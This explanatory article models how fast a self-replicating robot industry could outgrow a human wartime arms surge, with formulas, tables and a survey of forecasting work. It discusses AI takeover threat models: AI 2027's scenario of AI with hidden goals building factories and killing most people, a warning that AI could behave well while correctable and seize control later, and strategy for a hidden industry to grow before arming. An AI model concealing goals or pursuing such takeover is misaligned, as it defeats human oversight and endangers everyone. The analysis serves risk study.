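# Wartime production surges versus the compounding growth of a self-replicating robot industry

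## Two kinds of industrial growth

Countries that go to war usually make far more weapons within a few years than they made in peacetime. They do it mostly with existing industry, by running factories for longer hours, hiring unemployed people, and converting car plants to make aircraft and tanks. Output climbs steeply and then levels off. Nobody has built an automated industry, meaning factories, machines, robots and computers that can make more of themselves without human labour. Such an industry could instead start very small and keep doubling for as long as it had materials, energy and room.

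The human side starts with a large industry and multiplies its arms output once, while the automated industry starts with a small fraction of that output and keeps doubling it at a steady pace. The crossover time is when the automated industry's annual output equals the human side's. It might come two years after the start or twenty, depending on how small the automated industry is at first, how fast it doubles, and how far the human side can raise its output.

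### Why a surge levels off

A factory that runs one eight-hour shift, five days a week, uses 40 of the week's 168 hours. Running it around the clock would raise its output a little more than fourfold, provided the owner could find the workers and materials. The owner could make this gain only once, because the factory would then be running every hour of the week.

Converting civilian industry to arms production can raise arms output only so far. If a country raises the share of its industrial output that goes to arms from 4% to 40%, arms output goes up tenfold. It can then grow by at most another factor of two and a half, and only if civilians get nothing. Reopening idle plants and hiring unemployed and retired people are also one-time gains. Once those people are working, every new worker in an arms factory has to leave another job.

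A surge can be so large because these gains multiply one another. Doubling the hours worked and devoting five times the share of industry to weapons produces ten times as many weapons. But each gain has a limit, so their combined effect does too. A surge also lasts only as long as demand does. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that Second World War arms production grew for years and then dropped sharply when demand disappeared.

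Wartime surges draw on more than reserves, because countries at war also build new factories. But those factories need workers, which is the most important limit for this comparison. Factories can make machine tools in weeks but cannot make the machinists to run them. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that extra factories are of little use today because there would be no workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

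One-time gains can also occur outside war, and an automated industry could have one before it starts to compound. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a first stage in which AI systems direct human manual workers. It estimates a very roughly tenfold gain from this stage, combining factors of about 2 from more productive workers, about 3 from better-run organisations and about 2 from office workers moving to manual jobs. It uses doubling times only for the next stage, when robots replace the manual workers.

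### What compounding does

If a set of mines, mills, power plants, factories, computers and robots can make a complete second set in a year, including the robots that work in it, then two sets can make two more the following year, and four can make four more the year after that. The amount the industry adds each year is proportional to what it already has. No single robot needs to be able to build another. Forethought describes a more likely arrangement, in which a whole array of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the array reproduces as a whole.

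If the industry doubles every D years, then after t years it is 2^(t/D) times its starting size. Five doublings multiply its size by 32, ten by 1,024, and twenty by a little over a million. Ten doublings take ten years if D is one year, and five years if D is six months.

Most of that growth comes late. An industry that doubles ten times ends up 1,024 times its original size, but it has reached only about 3% of its final size after five doublings and half after nine. An industry that starts with a thousandth of its rival's output would look negligible for most of the time it takes to match it.

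A wartime surge may at first outpace a self-replicating robot industry. A country that raises its arms output tenfold in three years grows by a factor of about 2.15 a year on average, while an automated industry that doubles every year grows only eightfold over the same period. An observer who saw only the production figures would have trouble telling which of the two was compounding. The difference shows in the fourth year, when the country has no more working hours, workers or car plants to bring in and the automated industry doubles again.

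Human economies also compound, but slowly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, puts the doubling time of the modern human economy at about twenty years. At that pace, ordinary growth adds about 11% over a three-year surge, which is small enough to leave out of a first calculation. A small industry that grows exponentially can catch a larger one only if its growth rate is higher. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of two economies that grow at the same exponential rate, one starting at eight times the size of the other. The larger one always stays eight times larger. An automated industry can be expected to grow faster than a human economy because it could manufacture its own workforce.

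How fast a self-replicating robot industry doubles depends partly on its reinvestment share, the part of its output that goes into building more productive capacity instead of weapons or consumer goods. An industry that reinvests nothing beyond repairs doesn't grow, however advanced its robots are. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year at that rate, and every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. Construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a factory or machine and its first output, lengthens the doubling time further.

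These rates come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that American military planners then adopted it because they worried about a war with the Soviet Union and wanted to know how quickly industry could remobilize. Their planning for a surge contributed to the accounts now used to calculate a growth rate for robots.

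### Four symbols, and the difference between output and stockpile

The crossover calculation needs four quantities.

- M, the surge multiple, is how many times its pre-war level a country's arms output reaches at the peak of mobilization. A country that made 2,000 aircraft a year before the war and 20,000 a year at the peak has M = 10.
- T, the surge period, is the time from the start of mobilization to that peak. If a country starts in January 2030 and peaks in January 2033, T is three years, which is also the value in the standard example.
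- D, the doubling time, is the time an automated industry needs to double its output. If it makes 100 robots a month now and 200 a month nine months from now, D is nine months.
- s, the starting ratio, is the automated industry's output at the outset divided by human output of the same kind at the outset. If it makes 50 drones a month while human factories make 5,000, then s = 0.01.

The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. It compares the automized industry with the human side before the surge, so if the human side later multiplies its output by M, the automated industry has M times as much output to match. The ratio must also compare output of the same kind, because an industry could make a tenth as many drones as its opponents and no artillery shells, which gives it two different starting ratios. An industry that spends its first years on machine tools will also have a tiny s in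 weapons, which understates how many it could make if it switched over.

A side's output is what it makes per year, and its stockpile is everything it has made that still works. Two sides with equal output can have different stockpiles. Suppose the human side has surged to 1,000 drones a year and held that level for three years, so that it has at least 3,000 in store if none have been lost. An automated industry that doubles its output every year has now also reached 1,000 a year. It made 500 last year and 250 the year before, and however far back the series goes, its total stays under 2,000. How much this difference matters depends on how long the weapon lasts. Small drones at the front may last days or weeks, so the usable stock is little more than recent output. Warships last for decades, so a country that built its fleet early keeps the benefit.

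### Why anyone would compare them

Several accounts of how AI systems could take power from humans depend on physical industry. Forethought observes that many routes to an AI takeover require AI to control new physical infrastructure, and infers that faster industrial growth would, other things equal, let a takeover happen sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would gain enormous economic and military advantages, and that the default path from there leads to AI takeover. Binder, who is writing about rival states rather than rogue AI, says that military strength still depends on industrial capacity, and that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

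*AI 2027* contains the most detailed story. In one of its two endings, AI systems with hidden goals get permission to run factories in special economic zones. They use most of the new manufacturing capacity to build more, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. By 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and much of the ocean, and the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons, while drones hunt down the survivors.

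In that story, the governments welcome the factories, and the AI has already captured the institutions that would order a mobilization, so no human mobilization takes place and nobody is outproduced in a war. The two kinds of growth would race only if people recognised the automated industry as hostile while it was still small and turned their own industry against it. Such a mobilization is one conceivable defence, but none of the works discussed here proposes it, and treating it as a contest with a finishing time is this report's own framing. The framing makes the dispute checkable, because people who disagree about whether a wartime effort would settle the matter or only delay the outcome must disagree about M, T, D or s, or about whether output decides such a conflict.

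### Who has put the two side by side

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took America's wartime conversion as the precedent for turning car plants over to robots, after which the robot industry would double on its own. Benjamin Todd estimated the output of converted car plants in *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of machinery. At 80 kg per robot, and assuming that half the capacity survives the switch, those plants could make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

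A commenter on Todd's post distinguished human-run from AI-run growth more sharply than the post did. The commenter guessed that if people alone ran the effort with wartime urgency, robot output might grow about tenfold a year for a couple of years. With superintelligent AI in charge, output might reach a billion robots a year within about a year. *AI 2027* also describes both kinds of growth. Industry first converts as it did in the Second World War, only faster, and then robots build factories that build more robots until the robot economy is as large as the human one.

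In April 2026 Denain and Rivière studied wartime production surges more carefully than anyone earlier on this list. They compared production growth before and after several sudden jumps in demand, from wartime tanks to drones for Ukraine, and applied the acceleration to current robot output. They calculate that if demand took off at the end of 2027, growth at those rates would give 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, although their closer look at factories and components suggests somewhat fewer. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the build-up, and mostly set aside robots that build robots.

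These authors all use wartime conversion to judge how quickly people or AI systems could build robots. The surge is the first stage of the robot industry's growth, not an argument against it.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, comes closest to a crossover calculation. In a simple model there, an automated sector starts from nothing, receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output every year, and reinvests everything it makes. The sector's output matches the rest of the economy's after about five years if it receives 13% of GDP, and after about twelve if it receives 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 therefore adds only about seven years, as expected for a sector that doubles every year or so. But the existing economy in that model stays roughly constant and helps the automated sector grow, rather than resisting it or multiplying its own arms output.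 None of these works calculates when an industry that keeps doubling would match a human side whose output surges and then levels off, so the calculation that follows is original to this reference.

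## How to calculate the crossover time

The calculation expresses output in multiples of the human side's pre-war arms output, so human output starts at 1 and the automated industry's output starts at s. Time zero is when the human side begins to mobilize. The industry's "output" is what its factories could make in a year if they all made weapons, even while they are making more factories.

This simple model assumes that the same unit can measure both sides' weapons, that the doubling time stays constant, that nobody attacks the factories, and that the human side builds no self-replicating robots.

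In the standard example, a robot industry starts at s = 1% of human output and doubles every D = 6 months, while the human side multiplies its output by M = 10 over T = 36 months. These round numbers make the method easy to follow and are not forecasts.

### Meeting after the peak, or before it

Suppose human output grows by the same percentage every month until it peaks at M after T months, then stays there. Before the peak, output after t months is M^(t/T), which in the standard example is 2.2 after one year, 4.6 after two and 10 after three. The automated industry's output is s·2^(t/D), which is 0.04 after one year, 0.16 after two and 0.64 after three. When human output peaks, the automated industry can make about a sixteenth as much. It needs four more doublings to catch up, which take two more years.

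To get the date directly, set the industry's output equal to the human plateau: s·2^(t/D) = M. Dividing both sides by s gives 2^(t/D) = M/s. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log2, is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1, so log2(8) is 3 and log2(1,000) is just under 10. The industry therefore needs log2(M/s) doublings, and each takes D months:

crossover time = D · log2(M/s)

This is the plateau formula. In the standard example, M/s is 1,000, so the industry needs 9.97 doublings to catch up, which take 59.8 months. Without a surge, M is 1 and M/s is 100, so the industry needs 6.64 doublings, or 39.9 months. The surge therefore delays the crossover by about 20 months.

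The surge period T does not appear in the plateau formula. Whether human output climbs steadily or barely moves for two years and then jumps, the crossover comes on the same date, as long as output has reached M by then and stayed there.

A fast industry may catch up while human output is still climbing. The equation is then s·2^(t/D) = M^(t/T). Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives log2(s) + t/D = t·log2(M)/T, and collecting the terms in t gives the climb formula:

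crossover time = log2(1/s) / (1/D − log2(M)/T)

The numerator is how many doublings behind the industry starts. In the denominator, 1/D is how many doublings the industry completes per month, and log2(M)/T is how many the human side completes per month. Their difference is how fast the gap closes.

The plateau formula gives the crossover time if its result is T or later. If its result is earlier than T, human output has not yet reached M by then, so the industry must have caught up sooner, and the climb formula gives the crossover time. For example, if the doubling time in the standard example is three months, the plateau formula gives 29.9 months, which is before the peak at 36. The climb formula gives the correct time of 27.6 months, when human output has risen only 5.8-fold.

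Freitas and Zachary (1981) made an early estimate of this kind for a robot factory on the Moon, without a surge in human production. Their design, from a 1980 NASA summer study, starts with a 100-ton "seed" that makes 100 tons of its own components a year. They put humanity's industrial output at roughly 4 billion tons a year, 40 million times the seed's output. Matching it takes 25.3 doublings, so an industry that doubled once a year would need about 26 years, including a first year to set up. Their estimate was 18 years because they assumed that all the machines cooperate on each new unit, which then starts work sooner.

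D is the time in which output doubles, and it can be shorter than the time a factory takes to copy itself. For example, a factory that makes its own weight in a year, and puts every new part to work immediately, grows 2.7-fold in that year and doubles in about 8.3 months. Construction lag makes D longer.

### Crossover times for a three-year surge

The table gives crossover times in months. M = 1 means the human side does not surge. An asterisk marks cases where the robot industry catches up before human output peaks, so the climb formula applies.

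| Starting ratio (s) | Doubling time (D) | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 10.0 | 11.5* | 13.8* |
| 10% | 6 months | 19.9 | 27.1* | 39.9 |
| 10% | 12 months | 39.9 | 58.9 | 79.7 |
| 1% | 3 months | 19.9 | 23.0* | 27.6* |
| 1% | 6 months | 39.9 | 49.4 | 59.8 |
| 1% | 12 months | 79.7 | 98.7 | 119.6 |
| 0.1% | 3 months | 29.9 | 34.4* | 39.9 |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 59.8 | 69.3 | 79.7 |
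| 0.1% | 12 months | 119.6 | 138.6 | 159.5 |

The crossover times range from ten months to 13.3 years. Several numbers recur because the plateau formula depends only on D and the ratio M/s. For example, if the industry doubles every six months, the crossover takes 59.8 months whether the industry starts at 1% and faces a tenfold surge or starts at 0.1% and faces no surge.

### Which inputs matter most

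The crossover time is proportional to the doubling time D, so an industry that doubles half as fast takes twice as long to reach the crossover, provided the human side has peaked by then. M and s enter through a logarithm, so doubling M or halving s adds only one doubling time. In the standard example, a 10% error in D shifts the crossover by six months, while a 10% error in M shifts it by about 25 days.

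Solving the formula for M gives the surge the human side needs to stay ahead for a time t, which is M = s·2^(t/D). To stay ahead for ten years against an industry that starts at 1% and doubles every year, the human side needs a surge of a little over tenfold. If the industry doubles every six months, the required surge is about 10,500-fold, which is not a serious possibility.

In the standard example, the crossover comes about ten months later if mobilization raises production tenfold rather than threefold, but about five years later if the robot industry doubles every year rather than every six months.

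The starting ratio s matters despite the logarithm, because estimates of it could be wrong by several factors of ten. An industry that starts at a millionth of human output instead of a hundredth needs 13.3 more doublings. With a six-month doubling time, this delays the crossover from 5.0 years to 11.6.

A Forethought example with no surge shows how much the crossover time depends on D. A company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month. The plateau formula gives 8.6 doublings, since the company can stop partway through the ninth. Forethought thinks monthly doubling is unlikely when AI first matches human ability and estimates a doubling time of about a year, although a later note calls faster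 growth more plausible after a rapid run of improvements in AI software. At one doubling a year, the company would need 8.6 years to overtake the rest of the world.

Suppose the same 400-to-1 ratio described arms output, and the rest of the world increased its output tenfold over three years. The crossover would move from 8.6 months to 9.5 if the robot industry doubled every month, and from 8.6 years to 12.0 if it doubled every year.

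### How much time a surge buys

An M-fold surge that peaks before the crossover delays it by log2(M) doubling times, which is 3.3 for a tenfold surge and 1.6 for a threefold one. A tenfold surge therefore delays the crossover by 40 months if the robot industry doubles every year and by 20 months if it doubles every six months. If the industry doubles every three months and starts at 1%, the delay is less than eight months, because the industry catches up before the human side finishes mobilizing.

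A surge that multiplies human output by M over a time T has a doubling time of T/log2(M). A tenfold surge over three years doubles human output every 10.8 months, and a threefold surge over the same period doubles it every 22.7 months. Any industry with a longer doubling time than the surge falls further behind while the surge lasts. The denominator of the climb formula is then negative, so the two sides cannot meet until the surge is over.

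If a robot industry starts at 1% of human output and doubles every year, a tenfold surge in human output over three years widens the human lead from 100:1 to 125:1. The industry closes that gap in about seven more doublings, just under ten years after the start.

With a six-month doubling time, the robot industry grows faster than human production throughout the surge, rising from 1% of human output to 6.4%. When human output peaks, it is still about 16 times the robot industry's, down from 100 times at the start.

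Human output may not stay flat after the peak. If the human economy keeps doubling every twenty years throughout, as it does in peacetime, the crossover comes only slightly later. It moves from 59.8 months to 61.3 in the standard example, and from 119.6 months to 125.9 for a robot industry that doubles every year. A fall in human output would matter more, because tired workers, worn-out machines or a loss of political support could cut it quickly. If human output fell to half its peak, the robot industry would catch up one doubling time sooner.

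### Stockpiles cross later than output

When the two sides' outputs become equal, the human side still has the larger stockpile, so the robot industry needs more time to match it.

Total human output during the climb is T(M − 1)/ln(M), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the standard example, this is 11.7 years' worth of pre-war output, and human industry adds another ten years' worth every year after the peak. An industry that keeps doubling has made a total of about 1.44 doubling times' worth of its current output, less a small amount that depends on its starting output. With a six-month doubling time, this is about 8.7 months' worth, however large the industry becomes.

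When the two sides' rates of output become equal, at 59.8 months (5.0 years), the human side has made 31.6 years' worth of pre-war output and the industry has made 7.2. If all output on both sides counts as weapons and every weapon still works, the totals become equal after about 6.3 years. By then the industry is making six times as much per year as the human side. No simple formula gives the date when the totals become equal, because one grows linearly and the other exponentially, but it is easy to find by trial and error.

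The gap between the two crossover dates is wider when the robot industry grows more slowly. If it doubles every year, the two outputs cross after 10.0 years and the two stockpiles after 12.9 years.

If weapons wear out or get used up, the date when the robot industry's stockpile matches the human one moves closer to the date when its output does. Suppose each weapon lasts exactly one year. The human stockpile then stops growing a year after production reaches its peak, at ten years' worth of pre-war output, and the robot industry's stockpile matches it after 5.4 years.

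### If the human side starts late

Governments might take a year or more to recognise an automated industry as a threat. In the standard example, a one-year delay moves the human peak from 36 months to 48, which is still before the crossover at 59.8 months. The crossover doesn't move, because the industry grows at the same speed and must reach the same plateau.

The crossover time stays the same even though the industry quadruples during the lost year. If the clock restarts at mobilization, the industry starts at 4%, so M/s is 250 and the plateau formula gives 47.8 months. Adding the 12 months of delay brings the total back to 59.8 months.

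The human side can start mobilizing as late as D·log2(M/s) − T without changing the crossover time. In the standard example, that is 23.8 months. If the industry doubles every year, it is 83.6 months, or almost seven years. If the industry doubles every three months, even an immediate start is too late, because the human side would have had to begin mobilizing six months before the industry reached 1%.

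Once the human side misses that date, each extra month of delay in the standard example brings the crossover forward by about 1.24 months, because the human side loses a month of raising output and then has less time left to raise it. A three-year delay brings the crossover forward to 44.7 months. After a delay of 39.9 months, the industry has already matched the human side's peacetime output, and the surge can no longer postpone the crossover. The surge could not win back the lead either, because even a tenfold surge doubles human output more slowly than the industry doubles its own.

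Delaying the surge leaves the human side with fewer weapons even if the crossover date doesn't change. Each month of delay replaces a month at ten times pre-war output with a month at pre-war output, so the human side loses nine months' worth of pre-war production. If the surge starts as late as it can without changing the crossover date, the human side has a total of 13.7 years' worth of pre-war output at the crossover instead of 31.6. The stockpiles then become equal after 5.8 years instead of 6.3. Starting early therefore mainly gives the human side more weapons during the years of human superiority, and how much that helps depends on whether it uses them.

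### Weapons or more factories

The stockpile calculation overstated how much the automated industry could accumulate because it counted the same output twice. Steel and motors used to make missiles cannot also be used to build the next factory.

*The Economics of War* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this trade-off with a standard growth model in which output is proportional to the stock of capital (machines and buildings). The economy reinvests part of what is left after arms spending. Its growth rate is the share of output it reinvests, times output per unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. With the model's baseline values, an economy that buys no arms grows by 1% a year, and one that spends 40% of its output on arms shrinks by 1.4% a year.

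A human economy with these values gives up only a few percent of its size by fighting a three-year war, but a fast-growing industry gives up far more. An industry that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, but it grows only 2.3-fold if it spends 40% of its output on weapons.

Arms spending might offset some of this loss through military research. Chakraborty adds a term for such research, and growth in the model then peaks when arms take about 3% of output. But Chakraborty chose the term's values to produce a peak and did not estimate them from data, so the result is not evidence that an automated industry would grow faster by arming.

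If wear is small enough to ignore, an industry that spends a constant share w of its output on weapons doubles every D/(1 − w) months. Binder's estimated doubling times, about a year at full reinvestment and 20 months at half, roughly fit this rule. Only the share w counts when comparing the industry's output with human arms output. In the standard example, if the industry spends half its output on weapons from the start, its weapons output matches the human side's after 131.6 months, or about 11 years. A constant share of about 10% gives the earliest crossover, at 88.6 months.

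An industry that grows first and arms later does much better. If switching takes no time, it can reinvest everything for 59.8 months, then switch all its factories to weapons and match human arms output, but it stops growing. If it waits for one more doubling, until 65.8 months, it can match that output with half its capacity and keep growing at half speed.

The best time to switch from copying to production depends on the industry's goal. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall calculated it for machines that must build one large product as quickly as possible. Another round of copying delays the start of production but halves the time production takes, so it helps only if the time saved is longer than the round itself. Hall found that the machines should stop copying themselves when their total size reaches 69% of the size of the product. Production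 then takes 1.44 times as long as one round of copying.

Replicating first can save a lot of time. In one of Hall's examples, a microscopic assembler must build a system 200,000 times its own size, which would take it more than 600 years alone. If it first spends 472 hours replicating through 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 assemblers finish the job in another 42 hours, for a total of about three weeks.

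The same reasoning works when the target is a human stockpile that keeps growing. The industry should still make only weapons for the last 1.44 doubling times, or 8.7 months in the standard example. Before that, it reinvests everything for 6.4 years, by which time it could make seven times as much as the human side. It matches the human stockpile after 7.1 years. This date is more realistic than 6.3 years because it is based only on weapons that the industry could have built. If the industry instead spends 10% of its output on weapons throughout, matching the stockpile takes 9.2 years.

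Real factories would need time to retool. A six-month delay would set back the industry in the standard example by about as much time as starting at half the size. Freitas and Zachary thought their lunar factory should probably grow until it could meet demand and then reconfigure for production. They allowed for doing both at once, but preferred separate phases if the change meant rebuilding large parts of the factory. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) extends Hall's calculation to robots that build helper machines and tools as well as copies of themselves, with a different build time for each kind of product. A version for arms production would need similar distinctions between products, since a machine that makes robot joints may be useless for making explosives.

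Growing first leaves the industry almost undefended for years, but arming early would barely help. Suppose the industry in the standard example expects an attack after three years. If it makes only weapons from the first day, it will have weapons equal to 11 days of the human side's pre-war output by then. If it spends a constant 10% on weapons, it will have 12 days' worth. The best plan, reinvesting everything for 27 months and then making only weapons, gives it 62 days' worth. By the time of the attack, the human side will have made almost 12 years' worth. An industry this small could not make enough weapons to protect itself, so it would have to depend on secrecy, on human allies, or on people not wanting to attack it.

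## The case that a surge only buys time

Carl Shulman expects a self-replicating industry to keep doubling until it runs short of natural resources. If he is right, a country that multiplied its arms output in response could delay the point at which the industry overtakes it, but not prevent it. Shulman and others who expect this kind of growth were not writing about such a mobilization, so this conclusion is an inference from what they say about growth.

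### Shulman's conversion scenario

The scenario Shulman described to Patel in 2023 begins after AI systems have taken over most AI research. By then there are plenty of skilled AIs but very few robots for them to operate. Shulman estimated that the world produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. Hands were the scarcest part because manufacturers made them in very small batches, partly for lack of software to control them.

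The AI systems therefore start by directing human workers. A worker wears a headset and a smartphone, and an AI watches the job through the camera and explains each movement, so the worker needs no training. Shulman argues that even factory workers spend much of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to do. If physical movement is only about a tenth of all work, a rich country could get roughly ten times as much manual labour by moving everyone else into manual work. Shulman thinks coaching could also make workers in poor countries five or ten times as productive.

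These workers then convert the car industry, which made over 60 million cars and took in more than $2 trillion a year. Industrial robot makers took in tens of billions. Shulman estimates, based on mass, that the same plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year, and Todd calculated roughly the same number. Good robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but the makers would no longer have to pay for human skill, which accounts for most of the wage bill.

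Robots can work all 168 hours of the week, so a billion of them could put in as many hours as 4.2 billion people working 40 hours each. Shulman thinks robots would be producing more than human manual labor in less than a year. If the robot industry grew to ten times the size of today's car industry, it could make 10 billion robots a year, and human workers would hardly matter for physical tasks. Shulman estimates that from then on the industry would double in months.

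Shulman sees the Second World War as a precedent that AI could improve on, because American industry took several years to convert and had no superhuman intelligence managing every step. Kokotajlo makes the same comparison in the interview with Rodriguez. He argues that superintelligent systems would eventually be held back by their inability to act on the physical world, so they would invest heavily in robotics, convert car factories to making robots, as in wartime, and have a robot economy within months.

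Shulman's estimate of a billion robots a year is about what the plants could make after conversion, and it doesn't cover how long the conversion would take. Denain and Rivière estimated that a build-up under human managers would reach 10 to 30 million a year after three years. Binder, who assumes AI workers but no new technology, expects production to reach tens of millions within a few years. Shulman's figure is 33 to 100 times as high as Denain and Rivière's, and Shulman expects production to reach it sooner. Most of that difference has to come from superhuman management. Wartime records can't show how much such management would add, because humans ran all of those conversions.

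Even a slower conversion would help the robot industry a lot by raising the starting ratio. An industry that begins with converted car plants instead of a few pilot factories might start a hundred times larger, which would save it 6.6 doublings. AI-directed human labour could help too. Forethought estimates a tenfold gain from it, which is as large as the human surge in the standard example. If the robot industry got this gain before it started to compound, the gain would cancel the surge, and the crossover would come after 39.9 months instead of 59.8.

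The workers and car plants, however, belong to the human side. A plant that builds robots for an AI isn't building weapons to use against it, and people who knew they were in a conflict would presumably not put on the headsets. Shulman's conversion works only while people cooperate, either because they still control the AI systems or because they think they do.

### Why a larger surge adds so little

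Even a hundredfold surge in human output delays the crossover by only 6.6 of the robot industry's doubling times, and a thousandfold surge by about ten. If the robot industry doubles every six months, those delays are 3.3 years and five years. Each further delay of 20 months requires another tenfold increase in human output, which people have to achieve after they have already used up the spare factories and workers.

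A surge buys very little time when doubling times are shorter. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman gives the example of robotic machinery that doubles 12 times in a year, growing 4,096-fold. Against an industry like that, a tenfold surge would buy at most 3.3 months, and only if the human side completed it before being overtaken.

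The other half of the argument is that a human surge runs short of workers, a limit Shulman calls "the human bottleneck on the expansion of physical industry". An automated industry avoids this limit because it can make a robot to go with every new machine, so its later factories are as useful as its first.

Binder points out that an automated economy would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country with such an economy could have far more firepower than a populous country without one. Shulman adds that weapons could be much smaller if they didn't need human operators, since no country could find pilots for 100 billion insect-sized drones.

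Automation might not be complete. Binder considers an economy in which humans still have to do one task in 20. Production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This seems right for an economy at peace. But if those people were at war with the industry's owners or its AI systems, they could refuse to work, and a few missing tasks might stop production. The view therefore depends on more thorough automation in a conflict than ordinary growth requires.

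The argument also depends on the robot industry having room to grow well past the human peak. Shulman's energy figures suggest it would. Humanity uses about 10 trillion watts, and about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would give a thousand times as much power as people use now. If output rose in proportion to power, an industry on Earth could double about ten times beyond the size of today's world economy, and no surge in arms production could raise human output nearly that high.

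### What happens after the crossover

Shulman thinks that any balance between the two sides would be short-lived, even if the human side had only been matched in output and still had the larger stockpile. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of only a few decades gave the coalition a casualty ratio that Shulman recalls as hundreds or a thousand to one. He says that if one side went through this kind of industrial expansion a year or two before the other, it "might be no contest". The leader could have thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons on the ground, so even nuclear deterrence could fail.

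In the 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An automated industry would reach twice the human side's output one doubling time after matching it. If a lead in size brings a lead in technology that quickly, the human side would have months, or perhaps a year, after losing its lead in output before it had no chance of winning.

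These claims are about technology as much as output, and they could make the crossover time misleading in either direction. An industry with much better weapons could win before it matched human output. But the Gulf War is weak evidence about how far quality can make up for quantity, because both armies were human and the side with better weapons also had much more industry behind it.

The leader might not have to fight. Most sunlight falls on oceans and other places that no country uses, and Shulman imagines a state sending self-replicating machinery to the Moon and the asteroids while its rivals are still a year behind. By the time the rivals got the same technology, the leader might already hold the resources. A human arsenal large enough to deter an invasion wouldn't prevent this expansion unless people used it.

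### Could one company or a small country do it?

Several people have asked how small an actor could be and still end up with most of the world's industry. Davidson's essay for Forethought is mainly about the country that leads in AI. It concludes that this country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it worked hard to stop others from copying its technology. The essay deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries. A short appendix covers whether a single company could do the same.

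The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, and then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but very little of its machinery. Even $1 trillion a year wouldn't buy enough machinery to overtake everyone else. The company would therefore have to build physical capital that copied itself, and overtake the rest of the world before a competitor developed equally good AI, which in this scenario means doubling $1 trillion of capital every month for nine months.

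A company has one advantage over a country, which is that it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a country's firms compete to sell their technology abroad. But the company's government would have strong national-security reasons to step in. Davidson calls the outcome plausible but unlikely, though less unlikely if the race starts only after the rapid run of software improvements, because by then the company's AI would be much better at designing fast-replicating machines than the first human-level systems were.

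In the boldest version of the argument, a small country such as Israel develops superintelligence six months before anyone else, and progress is as fast as in *AI 2027*. Israel could sell software, drugs and video games to the rest of the world, spend the income on minerals and machinery, and convert its factories while larger countries were still working on their first robots. If technology advanced at 100 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Supporters of the argument think a lead of 20 to 40 years has been enough, over the past century, for a small country's army to beat a large one's.

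Their argument requires that the country have a substantial head start and that the rest of the world not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. They think a head start of years would certainly be enough and one of months might be, and they doubt that an embargo would necessarily work. They also accept that the country would eventually have to turn its economic lead into territory or resources in space, or everyone else would catch up.

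A country with 0.5% of world output would need 7.6 doublings to match the other 99.5%. To do so within a six-month lead, it would have to double its output every 24 days. At one doubling a year, it would take 7.6 years, or 11 years if the rest of the world increased its output tenfold. Total output may be the wrong measure, since it includes services such as restaurants and hairdressing that can't be used to build robots. Even so, the small-country version of the argument depends on much faster doubling than the general version, and Davidson doubts that doubling times would fall below three months so soon.

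The company argument and the small-country argument both assume that nobody attacks the industry or cuts off its supplies. This assumption matters most for a comparison with wartime mobilization, because people who mobilized against a hostile industry would be planning to do one or the other.

### What the view needs

The view holds only if the robot industry has a short doubling time, a starting ratio that isn't tiny, and enough time to grow undisturbed. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. The table shows the smallest starting ratio that would let an industry match a tenfold, three-year human surge by the time people first interfere with it.

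| Time undisturbed | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.24% | 16% | 125% |
| 5 years | 0.001% | 1% | 31% |
| 10 years | less than a billionth of 1% | 0.001% | 1% |

With ten undisturbed years, even a robot industry that doubles once a year can start at 1% of the size of the human arms industry and catch up. With only three years, it would have to start out larger than the human arms industry. A robot industry that doubles every three months could start very small in either case.

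Shulman and Binder both give reasons to expect governments to let the industry grow. Shulman thinks that if the United States held back, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow the factories and multiply its income a hundredfold. Binder makes a similar argument about American states and China, and concludes that "someone would say yes". Shulman also warns that AI systems could do their jobs very well while people could still correct them, and take control only when they had the chance. If the systems running the factories behaved like that, the industry's expansion would look like an economic boom, and the people profiting from it would have little reason to stop it.

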